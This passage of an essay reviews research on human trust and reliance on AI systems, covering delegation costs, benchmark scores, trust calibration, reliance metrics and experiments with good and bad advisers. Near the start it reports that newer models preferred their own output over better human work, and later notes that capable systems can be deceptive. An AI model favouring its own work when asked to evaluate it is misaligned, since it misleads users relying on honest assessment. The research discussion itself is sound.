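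People can also approve work without being able to check it. Hill describes a hypothetical decision in which an analyst writes a careful assessment, an AI system summarises it accurately, a manager turns the summary into a briefing and an executive approves the recommendation. Nobody makes an obvious error, but assumptions, doubts and disagreements can be lost at each stage, so the executive approves something without seeing what it depends on. Hill calls this "qualification attrition", but argues only from theory and does not measure how often it happens. If it does happen, the executive will think she is checking the work when she is delegating it. In the example, a check that catches nothing costs 83, so she would be better off delegating openly.

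Asking a system to check its own work may not help much either. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that when Epoch AI repeated its trial with newer models, the models preferred their own output to better work by people. If a user asks an agent whether its draft is better than hers, it will probably favour its own.

### Watching a system without depending on it

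A user can learn about some kinds of automation without taking any risk. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divide the functions that a machine can perform into four types, each of which people can automate to a different extent. For the tax return, they would be:

- **information acquisition**: the agent collects the client's bank statements and receipts
- **information analysis**: it adds up the expenses and estimates which ones are deductible
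- **decision and action selection**: it recommends which deductions to claim
- **action implementation**: it files the return

Lee and See point out that people can observe automation that acquires information even when they aren't relying on it. For example, if a system highlights possible targets on a screen, the operator can divide her attention between the highlights and the raw picture. The accountant can similarly compare the agent's list of receipts with the client's folder. She can also read its recommendation and ignore it, so she can observe the first three functions while still doing the return herself. Observing the agent's work helps only if the user can tell good work from bad, and the man with the cold can't.

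Users usually can't see how well a system carries out actions until they let it act. In Lee and See's example, an operator can't see how well an automatic controller runs a pump unless she lets it run the pump, and she stops getting new evidence about it when she returns to manual control. Similarly, an accountant can't see how an AI agent files tax returns without letting it file one. Replacement therefore usually requires users to depend on a system before they have seen it do the whole job, whereas assistance does not.

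A user could learn how an agent behaves by having it practise on a copy of the filing system, or by having it complete the form and wait for her approval before sending it. If she reads the form before approving it, the agent is still assisting her. She could also let the agent file a few simple returns where a mistake would do little harm. Lee and See mention operators who knowingly accept worse performance for a while to learn how a system behaves.

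Until she does something like this, the accountant has to infer how well the agent acts from how well it advises. That inference can be wrong because advising and acting require different abilities. In Epoch AI's trial, the models could suggest promising research directions but had more trouble designing feasible experiments. A user who had asked only for suggestions would have had good reason to find them credible, but much less reason to hand over the project.

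Delegating doesn't remove all the user's work. Parasuraman and colleagues warn that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity" and can impose new demands for coordination. The accountant who no longer fills in returns has to give the agent instructions, supply missing documents and deal with the tax office if something goes wrong. The example leaves out these tasks, so it slightly understates how much work delegation leaves to the user.

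### What test scores say about replacement

Most users can't measure a system's error rate themselves, but they can look up its results on tests run by others. A good score gives the system reputed credibility, but whether the score justifies replacing a person depends on what the test measures.

The Remote Labor Index comes closest to measuring this directly. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, it consists of 240 projects collected from 358 freelancers and worth a combined $144,000. Human evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with a paid professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they rate the AI's work at least as good.

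This rate has risen quickly. The best agent managed 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 that November, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. A client whose opinion of AI agents was a year old would now badly underestimate them.

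At a rate of 41.3%, the best agent still falls short on nearly 59% of projects, so a client who delegated all of them without checking would usually get worse work than a professional's. But it may still make sense to try the agent first. The projects are worth $600 on average. Suppose that running the agent and inspecting the result costs $50, and that the client hires a freelancer whenever the result isn't good enough. The expected cost is 50 + 0.587 × 600, or about $402, so the client saves nearly $200 per project. Trying the agent first would save money as long as each attempt cost less than about $248.

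This calculation generously assumes that the client can recognise inadequate work, which is easier with an animation than with a structural drawing. It also assumes that the projects the agent completes successfully are worth as much as those it fails, although its successes may be concentrated among the cheaper projects. If both assumptions hold, a system that usually fails can still be useful.

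Clients should also check that the system they are buying matches the one that was tested. For its 2026 results, the Center for AI Safety paired the models with stronger "scaffolding", the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work. Anthropic's figure is for Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting. The same model might do worse in an ordinary chat window.

When mistakes are serious, users need to know whether failures are rare enough, and an average is less useful for judging that. *Humanity's First Exam*, which Kelly and colleagues published in November 2026, separates accuracy on a single try from consistency. The difference matters to anyone who plans to delegate the same kind of task many times. If a system is right 97% of the time and its mistakes fall at random, it has only a 54% chance of completing 20 tasks without one. If it instead always fails on the same few questions,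 a user who learns which ones can keep those and delegate the rest.

A 97% success rate would also fall just short of the threshold in the earlier example, where delegating was best only if the error rate was below about 2.7%. Even if a system made no mistakes, a user would need to check about 111 answers to be 95% confident that its error rate was below that level. Few people will check that many answers carefully, so for tasks like this they need someone else's test, with questions similar to their own.

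Epoch AI tested models on its own work to avoid the problem of resemblance. In the October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (summarised in Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Its researchers graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

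Hong and colleagues stress that a task with a 65% score is still a failed task, and they reject the idea that the models could take over 65% of the work. The score also doesn't mean that the models had a 65% chance of success. If an employee had submitted the work, every piece would have needed revision or been rejected, so by this standard the models' error rate was 100%. The requirements they met may also have been the easier ones. Such work can still be helpful, but somebody has to find and fix each mistake, so the models assist that person rather than replace them.

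The November round shows how much a general ranking can mislead someone choosing an agent. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, but on Epoch AI's own tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. Neither met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre. Epoch AI is one small organisation with unusual work, so other employers might find a different gap or a different leader.

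The trial slightly understates what the models can do, because the researchers drop tasks that the models no longer find difficult. They removed a basic chart-making task from the October round after finding that Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI has since partly automated that step in its daily work. People can usually see at a glance whether a basic chart is acceptable, so using a system that sometimes fails takes little extra effort.

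## What it means for trust to match capability

An accountant should decide whether to check an AI agent's tax returns based on how often the agent gets them right, but in practice her decision depends partly on how much she trusts it. Lee and See judge how well trust matches a system's capability by the trust's calibration, resolution and specificity, and trust can meet one of these standards while failing another.

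### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. Too much trust can lead to overreliance, and too little can lead to underreliance.

Researchers have used the term in more than one way from the start. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) traces it to 1994, when Bauhs and Cooke applied it to the relation between a user's reliance, which is a behaviour, and a system's reliability. In the same year, Lee and Moray applied it to the relation between trust, which is an attitude, and capability. The review found that researchers still had no single definition of "appropriate trust" and often confused it with appropriate reliance.

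Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. If one system is right 95% of the time and another 55%, someone who trusts them almost equally has poor resolution.

Lee and See illustrate calibration and resolution with a diagram that has capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical axis. Trust matches capability along the diagonal, with overtrust above it and distrust below. Resolution is good when a range of capability corresponds to an equal range of trust, and poor when a wide range of capability corresponds to a narrow range of trust. A person who trusted every system equally would appear as a flat line. Her trust would be calibrated only for systems at the level of capability where that line crosses the diagonal, and she would overtrust less capable systems and distrust more capable ones.

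Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of a system or a particular moment. With high functional specificity, the man with the cold would trust a chatbot to explain what a decongestant does but not to spot drug interactions. With high temporal specificity, his trust would also follow short-term changes in what the chatbot can do, including those caused by the situation.

The officers of the *Royal Majesty* lacked temporal specificity. Their trust in the GPS did not fall when its antenna cable separated.

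### One average, several results

Suppose a system is right on 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, and a user faces equal numbers of each. Working alone, she is right on 60% of each kind. She follows the system whenever she thinks it is more likely to be right than she is. The table shows five patterns of trust, where trust is how likely she thinks the system is to be right.

| Trust on easy tasks | Trust on hard tasks | Average trust | Follows the system on | Tasks right |
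|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 70% | Both | 70% |
| 72% | 68% | 70% | Both | 70% |
| 90% | 50% | 70% | Easy tasks | 75% |
| 95% | 55% | 75% | Easy tasks | 75% |
| 50% | 90% | 70% | Hard tasks | 55% |

The system is right 70% of the time overall, so four of these five patterns match its capability on average. Yet their results range from 55% to 75%, and 55% is worse than working alone.

A user who trusts the system at 70% on every task is right about it overall, because 70% of its answers are correct. But she follows it on hard tasks, where she would do better by herself, and this lowers her overall accuracy by five percentage points. A user who trusts it at 72% on easy tasks and 68% on hard ones has some functional specificity but poor resolution, because her trust differs by 4 points while the system's capability differs by 40. The difference in her trust is in the right direction but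 too small to change what she does.

The user whose trust is 95% on one kind of task and 55% on the other overtrusts the system on both, but she still gets the best possible result because neither error moves her trust across the 60% threshold.

A published accuracy figure of 70% could produce the flat pattern but not the better ones, which require the user to tell tasks that are easy for the system from tasks that are hard for it. Her own sense of difficulty wouldn't help, because she does equally well on both.

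### Why specificity is hard with general-purpose models

People can trust some parts of a system more than others when the parts are clearly separate. In experiments that Lee and See describe, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. Those operators could see which controller did which job. A chatbot answers questions about tax, poetry and blood pressure in the same window and the same manner, so users have to work out where one ability ends and another begins.

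*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI agent's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied these inferences in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements, using questions from 79 tasks that ranged from law and literature to reasoning puzzles.

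People did not revise their estimates for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, so the researchers looked for pairs that would change people's minds. They also trained a small language model, BERT, to predict when people would revise their estimates. It scored 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.60 for a method that used only whether the first answer was correct. People therefore generalise in fairly consistent ways. BERT also predicted that they would revise their estimates more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

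People's inferences about what a model can do may be consistent and still be wrong. The model Llama-2 70B correctly worked out Claire's position at the end of a football match in which the players had swapped places. People who saw this became more confident that it could answer an almost identical question about Alice, but it got that one wrong.

Vafa and colleagues give an example of how a more capable model can make more errors in use. One model can answer only arithmetic questions. Another can also answer questions about multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. After a short trial, a user gives the first model only her arithmetic questions and the second all her mathematics questions. If she has ten questions of each of the three kinds, the first model gets all ten of its questions right, while the second gets twenty right and ten wrong. The second has a higher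 error rate even though it can do everything the first can. Whether the user is worse off depends on how much harm the mistakes do, since the second model also leaves her twenty fewer questions to answer herself.

To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues scored eight of them on how well people's expectations matched the models' answers. GPT-4 scored best, at 0.569 out of 1, for a user who only needs to think a model is more likely right than wrong. For a user who needs to be 99% sure, it scored worst, at 0.379, while the much weaker Alpaca 7B scored best, at 0.392. The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

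That conclusion is tentative because the gap is small and the expectations were BERT's predictions of what people would think. At the 99% setting, the score also depends almost entirely on how doubtful people are about the questions a model gets wrong, and GPT-4's lower number of errors does not improve it. So people may be slightly more confident in GPT-4 on the questions it gets wrong without losing more by using it. These models are also old, and newer ones fail on different questions.

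People generalise badly about a machine partly because they expect it to have trouble with the same things they do. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) describes experiments in which participants rated an AI that looked for people in images. Its ratings fell by about 30 points when it missed someone who was barely visible, and by about 12 more when the missed person was easy for a human to see. The extra penalty makes sense if missing an easy case reveals a wider weakness, but the images that are easy for a person may not be easy for a machine.

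*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found that people project in a similar way when they predict what GPT-4o would choose for a user. On average, their predictions were much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. The experiment tested predictions of choices, not of accuracy, but someone who projected in the same way when judging a model's abilities would misjudge which tasks it can do.

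In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) cite a survey of 48,340 people, who were more willing to trust AI in healthcare than generative AI or AI in human resources. They argue that "Do people trust AI?" should become "Trust which AI to do what?" But these distinctions follow product labels, which can overlap. A chatbot that answers a question about decongestants is generative AI doing healthcare work, so it's unclear whether the person asking would trust it as healthcare AI or as generative AI.

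### What questionnaires can show

*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use questionnaires to measure it. The most popular questionnaire dates from 2000 and has twelve statements, seven expressing trust and five expressing distrust. Its creators treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale, so many researchers reverse the scores for the five distrust statements and average all twelve.

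Scharowski and colleagues tested whether a twelve-statement questionnaire about trust and distrust can be treated as a single scale. They surveyed 1,485 people who had watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. A single scale fitted the answers poorly, and the fit became acceptable only when trust and distrust were treated as separate. Averaging all twelve answers can therefore give the same score to someone with no strong opinion and someone who is both impressed and wary. The wording may explain part of the split, since every trust statement is positive and every distrust statement is negative. Still, people should actively distrust a bad system, and a study that measures only trust can't show whether they do. Scharowski and colleagues report that only 6% of papers on human–AI interaction measure distrust.

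Even a sound questionnaire measures only how much people trust a system. To assess calibration, researchers must also account for what the system can do. In *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) reviewed 96 studies that tried to do this. The most common method was to check whether people trusted a reliable system more than an unreliable one. People who do could still overtrust both. For example, they might expect 95% accuracy from a system that is right 70% of the time, and 85% from one that is right 50% of the time.

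Other researchers calculate how strongly trust correlates with reliability, but people who overreact to every change can also produce a strong correlation. Eighteen papers instead compared people's behaviour with an ideal, such as the number of images a participant should hand over to an automated aid. This comparison can reveal both overreliance and underreliance, but it can't establish that trust caused either, because some people delegate just to save themselves work.

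### Scoring what people do with advice

In many experiments, people answer a question alone, see an AI's advice and then answer again. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, introduced two ratios for this design, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) restates:

- **relative AI reliance** = cases where the person was wrong, the AI was right and the person switched to the right answer ÷ all cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right
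- **relative self-reliance** = cases where the person was right, the AI was wrong and the person kept the right answer ÷ all cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

Someone who always follows the AI scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance, so neither ratio is very informative alone. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) shows why researchers should report both. Explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with feature-based explanations, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. Reporting only relative AI reliance would have made examples look like a clear improvement.

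The rate of "appropriate reliance", the share of cases in which people accept right advice or reject wrong advice, can mislead. In the experiment behind *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised this rate by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but they did not help people tell right advice from wrong. People overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be chance. The rate probably rose because people followed the AI more and it was usually right.

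Researchers use different names for the same outcome. When a person is wrong and switches to the AI's correct answer, one scheme calls this "appropriate reliance", another "correct AI reliance" and a third "beneficial over-reliance", according to a table in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026). The review also found little research on how valid these schemes are.

### Relying too much or failing to tell the difference

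In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object to judging reliance by whether each piece of advice turned out to be right, because a user deciding whether to follow advice can know only how likely it is to be right. She can err by relying on the AI too often or too seldom, or by relying on it in the wrong cases.

To separate these problems, Guo and colleagues look only at cases where the person and the AI give different answers. The person's reliance level is the probability that she then goes with the AI:

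reliance level = P(she chooses the AI's answer, given that it differs from her own)

They compare her results with those of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and always picks the answer more likely to be right. They also work out the best result that anyone could achieve at her reliance level. This splits her shortfall in two:

- **reliance loss** = ideal result − best result possible at her reliance level
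- **discrimination loss** = best result possible at her reliance level − her actual result

If each task has two possible answers and the user's mistakes are unrelated to the system's, she and the system will agree on 54 of 100 tasks and be right on 42 of those. They will disagree on 21 easy tasks, where the system is right 18 times, and on 25 hard ones, where it is right 10 times. She does best by following the system on the 21 easy disagreements and keeping her own answer on the 25 hard ones. This gives 42 + 18 + 15 = 75 right answers and a reliance level of 21/46, or 46%.

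| What she does when they disagree | Tasks right | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the system | 70 | 100% | 0% | 5 | 0 |
| Follows it 70% of the time, at random | 67 | 70% | 30% | 2.2 | 5.8 |
| Follows it 46% of the time, at random | 64.6 | 46% | 54% | 0 | 10.4 |
| Follows it on easy tasks only | 75 | 64% | 83% | 0 | 0 |

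The losses are in tasks per hundred. Guo and colleagues divide them by the most that combining the two sources could add. Here that is 5, the difference between the ideal result and the system's result on its own.

The user who follows the system 70% of the time illustrates a contradiction that Guo and colleagues find in earlier research. She does better than she would alone but worse than the system, which suggests that she should rely on it more. But she accepts wrong advice over her own right answer 12.6 times on average and rejects right advice 8.4 times, so by the usual definition her main problem is overreliance. The framework attributes most of her loss to discrimination. The next row shows that if she relied on the system less, but still at random, she would do worse even though her reliance level would be ideal.

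The last row shows that a perfect score on both ratios is the wrong target. This user makes the best choice she can every time, but her relative AI reliance is only 64%, because on ten hard tasks the system happens to be right when she has good reason to prefer her own answer. The two ratios are still informative together, because they add up to 100% for the three users who can't tell the tasks apart and to more than 100% for the user who can.

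The names of the losses can also mislead. When a user always follows the system, the framework attributes her whole loss to relying on it too much, but following it every time is her best policy until she learns which tasks are hard.

Both methods also require the person to have their own answer. Guo and colleagues assume this explicitly, and it suits experiments in which participants commit to an answer before seeing any advice. It is a poor fit for the man with the cold, who asked the chatbot because he didn't know.

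### Whether trust and capability share a scale

Lee and See's diagram treats a unit of trust as equal to a unit of capability. But capability may be a success rate, whereas trust, as they define it, is an attitude. Someone who gives a chatbot 4 out of 5 on a questionnaire isn't claiming that it is right 80% of the time. The example with easy and hard tasks avoids this problem only by replacing trust with an estimated probability, which is strictly speaking a belief.

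*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) compared trust ratings directly with an AI's performance. In the study, 418 people in the UK saw fifteen AI predictions about whether a skin lesion was melanoma. Their scores on a general trust questionnaire, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, were closest to the AI's recall, the share of melanomas it caught. Their ratings of individual predictions were closest to its accuracy on the cases they had seen. The researchers suspect that these matches may be coincidences. Still, the same person could look well calibrated against one measure of performance and badly calibrated against another.

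Everett and colleagues argue that trust depends on whether a system seems moral as well as whether it performs well, and that many questionnaires mix the two. One widely used scale includes questions about both the system's reliability and its integrity. Measuring a system's accuracy can't show whether people are right to believe it has integrity. A capable system can also be deceptive, so trust that matches its accuracy may still exceed its trustworthiness.

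These are good reasons not to subtract an accuracy figure from a questionnaire score, but the idea of a match is still meaningful. To choose well, a user only has to trust the system enough to follow it when that is the better option, and not so much that she follows it when it isn't. Guo and colleagues assess this without a trust scale by measuring everything in terms of results.

Researchers can also ask people how often they expect a system to be right. When Ventura and colleagues did so, the estimates correlated with trust ratings at 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Expected accuracy may be most of what people mean by trust in a prediction. The correlation may also arise because people tend to put similar sliders in similar places.

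### Whether stated trust matters

People's statements about an AI system are a weak guide to how they use it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its advice, so their reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

People's stated trust in an AI system can be higher or lower than their use of it would suggest. Everett and colleagues cite studies in which people said they trusted an AI system but did not use it. In another study, people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones but changed their judgements about as much on the advice of either. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) points out that many programmers distrust the accuracy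 of AI assistants but use them anyway. It therefore criticises studies that treat a programmer's acceptance of generated code as a measure of trust.

People may also rely on a system because it suits them. Everett and colleagues describe a dice experiment in which people were more likely to cheat when they could delegate the decision to an opaque algorithm. Lee and See define trust in terms of the person's own goals. Calibration measures whether that trust is accurate, not whether the person behaves well, so someone who cheats could have perfectly calibrated trust in how well the algorithm would help.

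A weak correlation between trust and reliance is consistent with Lee and See, who expect self-confidence, workload and the effort of using a system to affect reliance too. It may come partly from users who distinguish well between tasks the system does well and tasks it does badly. In the first table, people whose trust averaged 70% followed the system on either all the tasks or half of them, depending on how their trust varied across tasks, so a single overall rating could not have predicted how often they followed it.

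Better calibrated trust does not necessarily lead to better decisions. According to Mehrotra and colleagues, Bauhs and Cooke found that information about an expert system helped users judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

### Trust that is right by luck

Suppose the man with the cold trusts his chatbot to be right about 70% of the time because it greets him warmly, and it really is right 70% of the time on questions about colds. His trust is calibrated, but a warm greeting is not good evidence of accuracy. Baltes and colleagues explain that philosophers call trust "well-grounded" if it matches the trustee's real trustworthiness and "justified" if the person formed it on good evidence. The man's trust is well-grounded but not justified. If he had instead trusted a bad chatbot because of convincing but forged test results, his trust would be justified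 but not well-grounded.

Alon Jacovi and colleagues introduced the related terms "warranted" and "unwarranted" trust to research on AI in 2021. Scharowski and colleagues summarise warranted trust as trust that is calibrated with trustworthiness, but that wording would include trust that matches trustworthiness only by luck. Wischnewski and colleagues are stricter and class trust as unwarranted if it comes from a system's human-like appearance or its reputation, because neither makes the system more reliable. This seems right about appearance but too strict about reputation, because a reputation that comes from honest testing does depend on how reliable the system is.

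One test of whether trust matches capability is whether the trust would fall if the system became less competent and nothing else changed. Trust based on regularly published test results would fall once the next results came out, but trust based on a greeting would not, because the company could install a worse model and keep the greeting. Experiments on greetings, job titles and confident wording do the reverse by changing the cue and keeping competence the same.

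The reason a person's trust matches a chatbot's capability matters when he asks more than one kind of question. If a man trusts a chatbot because it greets him warmly, his trust may happen to match its accuracy on a question about a cold, and he will make the same choice as someone who reached that level of trust for a better reason. But if he next asks about combining two drugs, and the chatbot gets only 30% of those questions right, it will greet him just as warmly and he will probably trust it too much.

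## How credibility changes with experience

Someone who trusts a chatbot because of its friendly greeting will soon have better evidence, once some of its answers turn out right and others wrong. Experience can correct a misleading first impression, but only if the person keeps using the chatbot and notices its mistakes. Whether they do either depends partly on how much they already trust it.

### Trust, use and observation

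Lee and See describe trust and reliance as a closed loop. A person's trust affects how much she uses a system, her use determines what she sees of its performance, and what she sees changes her trust. If she distrusts the system, she probably won't use it, so she learns little about it and has no reason to trust it more. If she trusts it highly, she tends to monitor it less, so her trust may keep growing even if it occasionally fails.

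The loop can turn a small difference in trust into a large one. Suppose one operator trusts a controller just enough to switch it on, and another trusts it slightly less and works manually. The first sees the controller working and trusts it more, while the second sees nothing that would change his mind. Lee and See think this may be why people's trust in the same machine varies so much, and why operators can end up using either fully automatic or fully manual control. Similarly, someone who gave up on chatbots in 2023 because one invented a reference has seen none of the improvement since.

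Experience can also lead a user who trusts a system to overestimate its accuracy. Suppose a system is right 70% of the time, and she checks one answer in five and assumes the rest are right. Out of 100 answers, 30 are wrong, but she finds only six of them, so the system seems to her to be right 94% of the time. If she therefore starts checking only one answer in ten, it will seem to be right 97% of the time.

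For *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 77 people from two universities to rank survival equipment, summarise an article and plan a trip with a chatbot. They planted plausible errors in the chatbot's responses. People whose final work contained more of these errors tended to skip careful reading at the start, copy whole sections and edit little. Some hesitated and asked the chatbot follow-up questions, but still accepted the false information.

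These results do not show that trust caused the copying. Anyone who pastes a whole response also pastes any errors in it, so copying and overreliance partly overlap by definition. Liu and colleagues also set time limits and told participants to use the chatbot, which probably made them check less than they would have at their own pace.

### How quickly trust follows a fault

In experiments by John Lee and Neville Moray, operators' trust fell gradually after a fault and recovered gradually once the fault ended. Lee and See distinguish acute faults, such as a maintenance problem that engineers repair, from chronic ones, such as a software bug. Trust falls and then recovers after an acute fault, but a chronic fault keeps lowering it until operators understand the fault and learn to work around it.

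In Lee and Moray's 1994 model of operators' reliance on automation, trust takes time to adjust after a fault. The fault affects trust most at first and less later, so trust approaches its new level along an exponential curve.

Suppose that a user's trust and a system's capability are both 90 on a scale from 0 to 100. A fault then lowers capability to 50, and each round of use closes a fifth of the gap between the two:

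new trust = old trust + 0.2 × (capability − old trust)

Her trust is 90 + 0.2 × (50 − 90) = 82 after one round, about 63 after five and about 54 after ten. She trusts the system too much throughout because her trust adjusts too slowly to the fault, which means it has too little temporal specificity.

The lag can do more harm if her trust also determines whether she uses the system. Suppose she would score 70 by working alone, so she uses the system only while her trust in it is above 70. She relies too much on the faulty system for four rounds, until her trust has fallen to about 66, and then goes back to working alone. If an engineer now repairs the fault, capability returns to 90, and one round of use would raise her trust to 71, enough to bring her back. But she no longer uses the system, so she doesn't see the improvement and may avoid the system indefinitely.

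Operators in Lee and Moray's experiments did not fully regain their trust when the automation became more reliable. Lee and See suggest this may be partly because operators who have switched to manual control can't easily observe the automation.

Adjusting trust faster would not necessarily help, because even a good system sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time, and a user's trust in it starts at 90. She scores each right answer as 100 and each wrong one as 0, and each answer moves her trust a fifth of the way towards its score. One mistake then lowers her trust to 72, and she keeps using the system. If each answer moved her trust halfway instead, the same mistake would lower it to 45, and she would abandon a system that is more capable than she is. Even at the slower rate, there is a 34% chance of a second mistake among the next four answers, which would take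 her trust below 70 and lead her to stop using the system.

A bad start can have a lasting effect on trust. Lee and See cite a 1998 study by Jean Fox and Deborah Boehm-Davis in which low reliability at first led to lower trust and reliance even after the system had improved. Trust was more resilient when reliability started high and then declined. The formula above can't explain this by itself, because in it the effect of any starting point fades with use. Lee and See suggest that the loop may be responsible, since people who distrust a system use it less and then come to distrust it more.

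A fault's predictability affects trust as much as its size does. In experiments that Lee and See review, small faults with unpredictable results affected trust more than large faults that always produced the same error. An operator whose pump always delivers ten litres too little can ask for ten more, but he can't correct for a pump that is sometimes two litres over and sometimes two litres under. Tseng and Fogg similarly write in *Credibility and Computing Technology* that a computer can regain lost credibility by providing good information for a long time, or by repeating the same error until users learn to allow for it. Both require people to keep using the computer, and many will have stopped.

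Language models often make the less predictable kind of mistake, as Llama-2 did with the football players. A user who has seen one such mistake can't easily work out which other answers to correct.

The error rate that people tolerate depends on the system and the situation. Lee and See report estimates that trust drops sharply once reliability falls below 90%, 70% or 60%. Tseng and Fogg cite a study in which drivers did not dismiss a car navigation system with error rates as high as 30%, but Tseng and Fogg expect that people would reject a cash machine that was wrong that often.

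### Four experiments with good and bad advisers

Unlike operators in the early experiments, who could usually see whether a pump was working, people who ask a chatbot a question often can't tell whether the answer is right. Jones and colleagues examined how much this matters in four experiments published in November 2026, including the comparison of advice with and without feedback described earlier.

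Each participant answered 30 two-choice questions and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer. When feedback was given, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

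The table shows how many people ended up choosing the adviser's answer to the fifth question.

| Adviser | Feedback | Participant's original answer to the fifth question | After four right answers | After two right and two wrong | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Yes | Unsure | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Language model | No | Unsure | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Language model | Yes | Sure and right | 67% | – | 21% |
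| Language model | No | Sure and right | 38% | – | 48% |
| One-line hint | Yes | Sure and right | 25% | – | 6% |
| One-line hint | No | Sure and right | 19% | – | 16% |
| Language model | Yes | Sure, but right only half the time | 90% | 55% | – |
| Another person | Yes | Sure, but right only half the time | 51% | 45% | – |

The first two rows come from separate experiments with students, the next four from a larger student experiment with randomly assigned feedback, and the last two from an experiment with paid adults.

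Without feedback, the adviser's record made no reliable difference, and even the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. In terms of the earlier formula, each conversation closed none of the gap between trust and capability.

With feedback, people learned from the adviser's record, but not as much as they could have. When they were unsure of their own answer, 61% still adopted the answer of an adviser that had just been wrong four times in a row. Yet they rated their willingness to follow the same adviser in a real situation at only 2.5 out of 7, so they relied on it more than their rating suggests. An adviser that is always wrong about two-choice questions is useful, because people can choose the other answer.

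The 67% who followed the adviser with the perfect record all accepted a wrong answer. The fifth question was the one that the participant had answered correctly with most confidence, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer to it. Following the adviser may still have been reasonable, because participants had just seen it answer four questions out of four correctly, while only two of their own confident answers to those questions had been right. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. A good record can therefore make a system's next mistake more dangerous, as it did for the officers of the *Royal Majesty* after years of reliable GPS.

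People could sometimes recognise bad advice without feedback. In the larger student experiment, when the language model disagreed with participants on earlier questions, those without feedback adopted its answer 81% of the time if it was true, but only 48% if it was false. Yet these disagreements did not make them more sceptical of the adviser on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

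People also learned little from feedback about whether the adviser was honest. The researchers had instructed the language model to give wrong answers, but participants who had seen it fail four times thought it about as likely to be mistaken (5.7 out of 7) as to be deliberately misleading them (5.9). Similarly, a user can learn from experience that a travel assistant recommends bad hotels without learning whether it is incompetent or takes payments from the hotels.

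### Hints and human advisers

The one-line hint named an answer without giving an argument. People followed hints 17% of the time and conversations 42% of the time, but feedback about the adviser's past accuracy affected reliance on both. On the main measure, Jones and colleagues found no reliable difference between the two in how much this record mattered. People may therefore have learned how reliable the adviser's answers were, just as they might with a warning light, while conversation made each answer more persuasive whatever the record. A second measure, the change in people's confidence, gave weak evidence that the record mattered more in conversations.

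In the experiment with human advisers, participants talked to either GPT-5 or another participant. Across five conversations, they ended up with GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. A perfect record raised reliance on GPT-5 to 90%, from 55% when it had given two right and two wrong answers. For human advisers, the increase from 45% to 51% could be due to chance.

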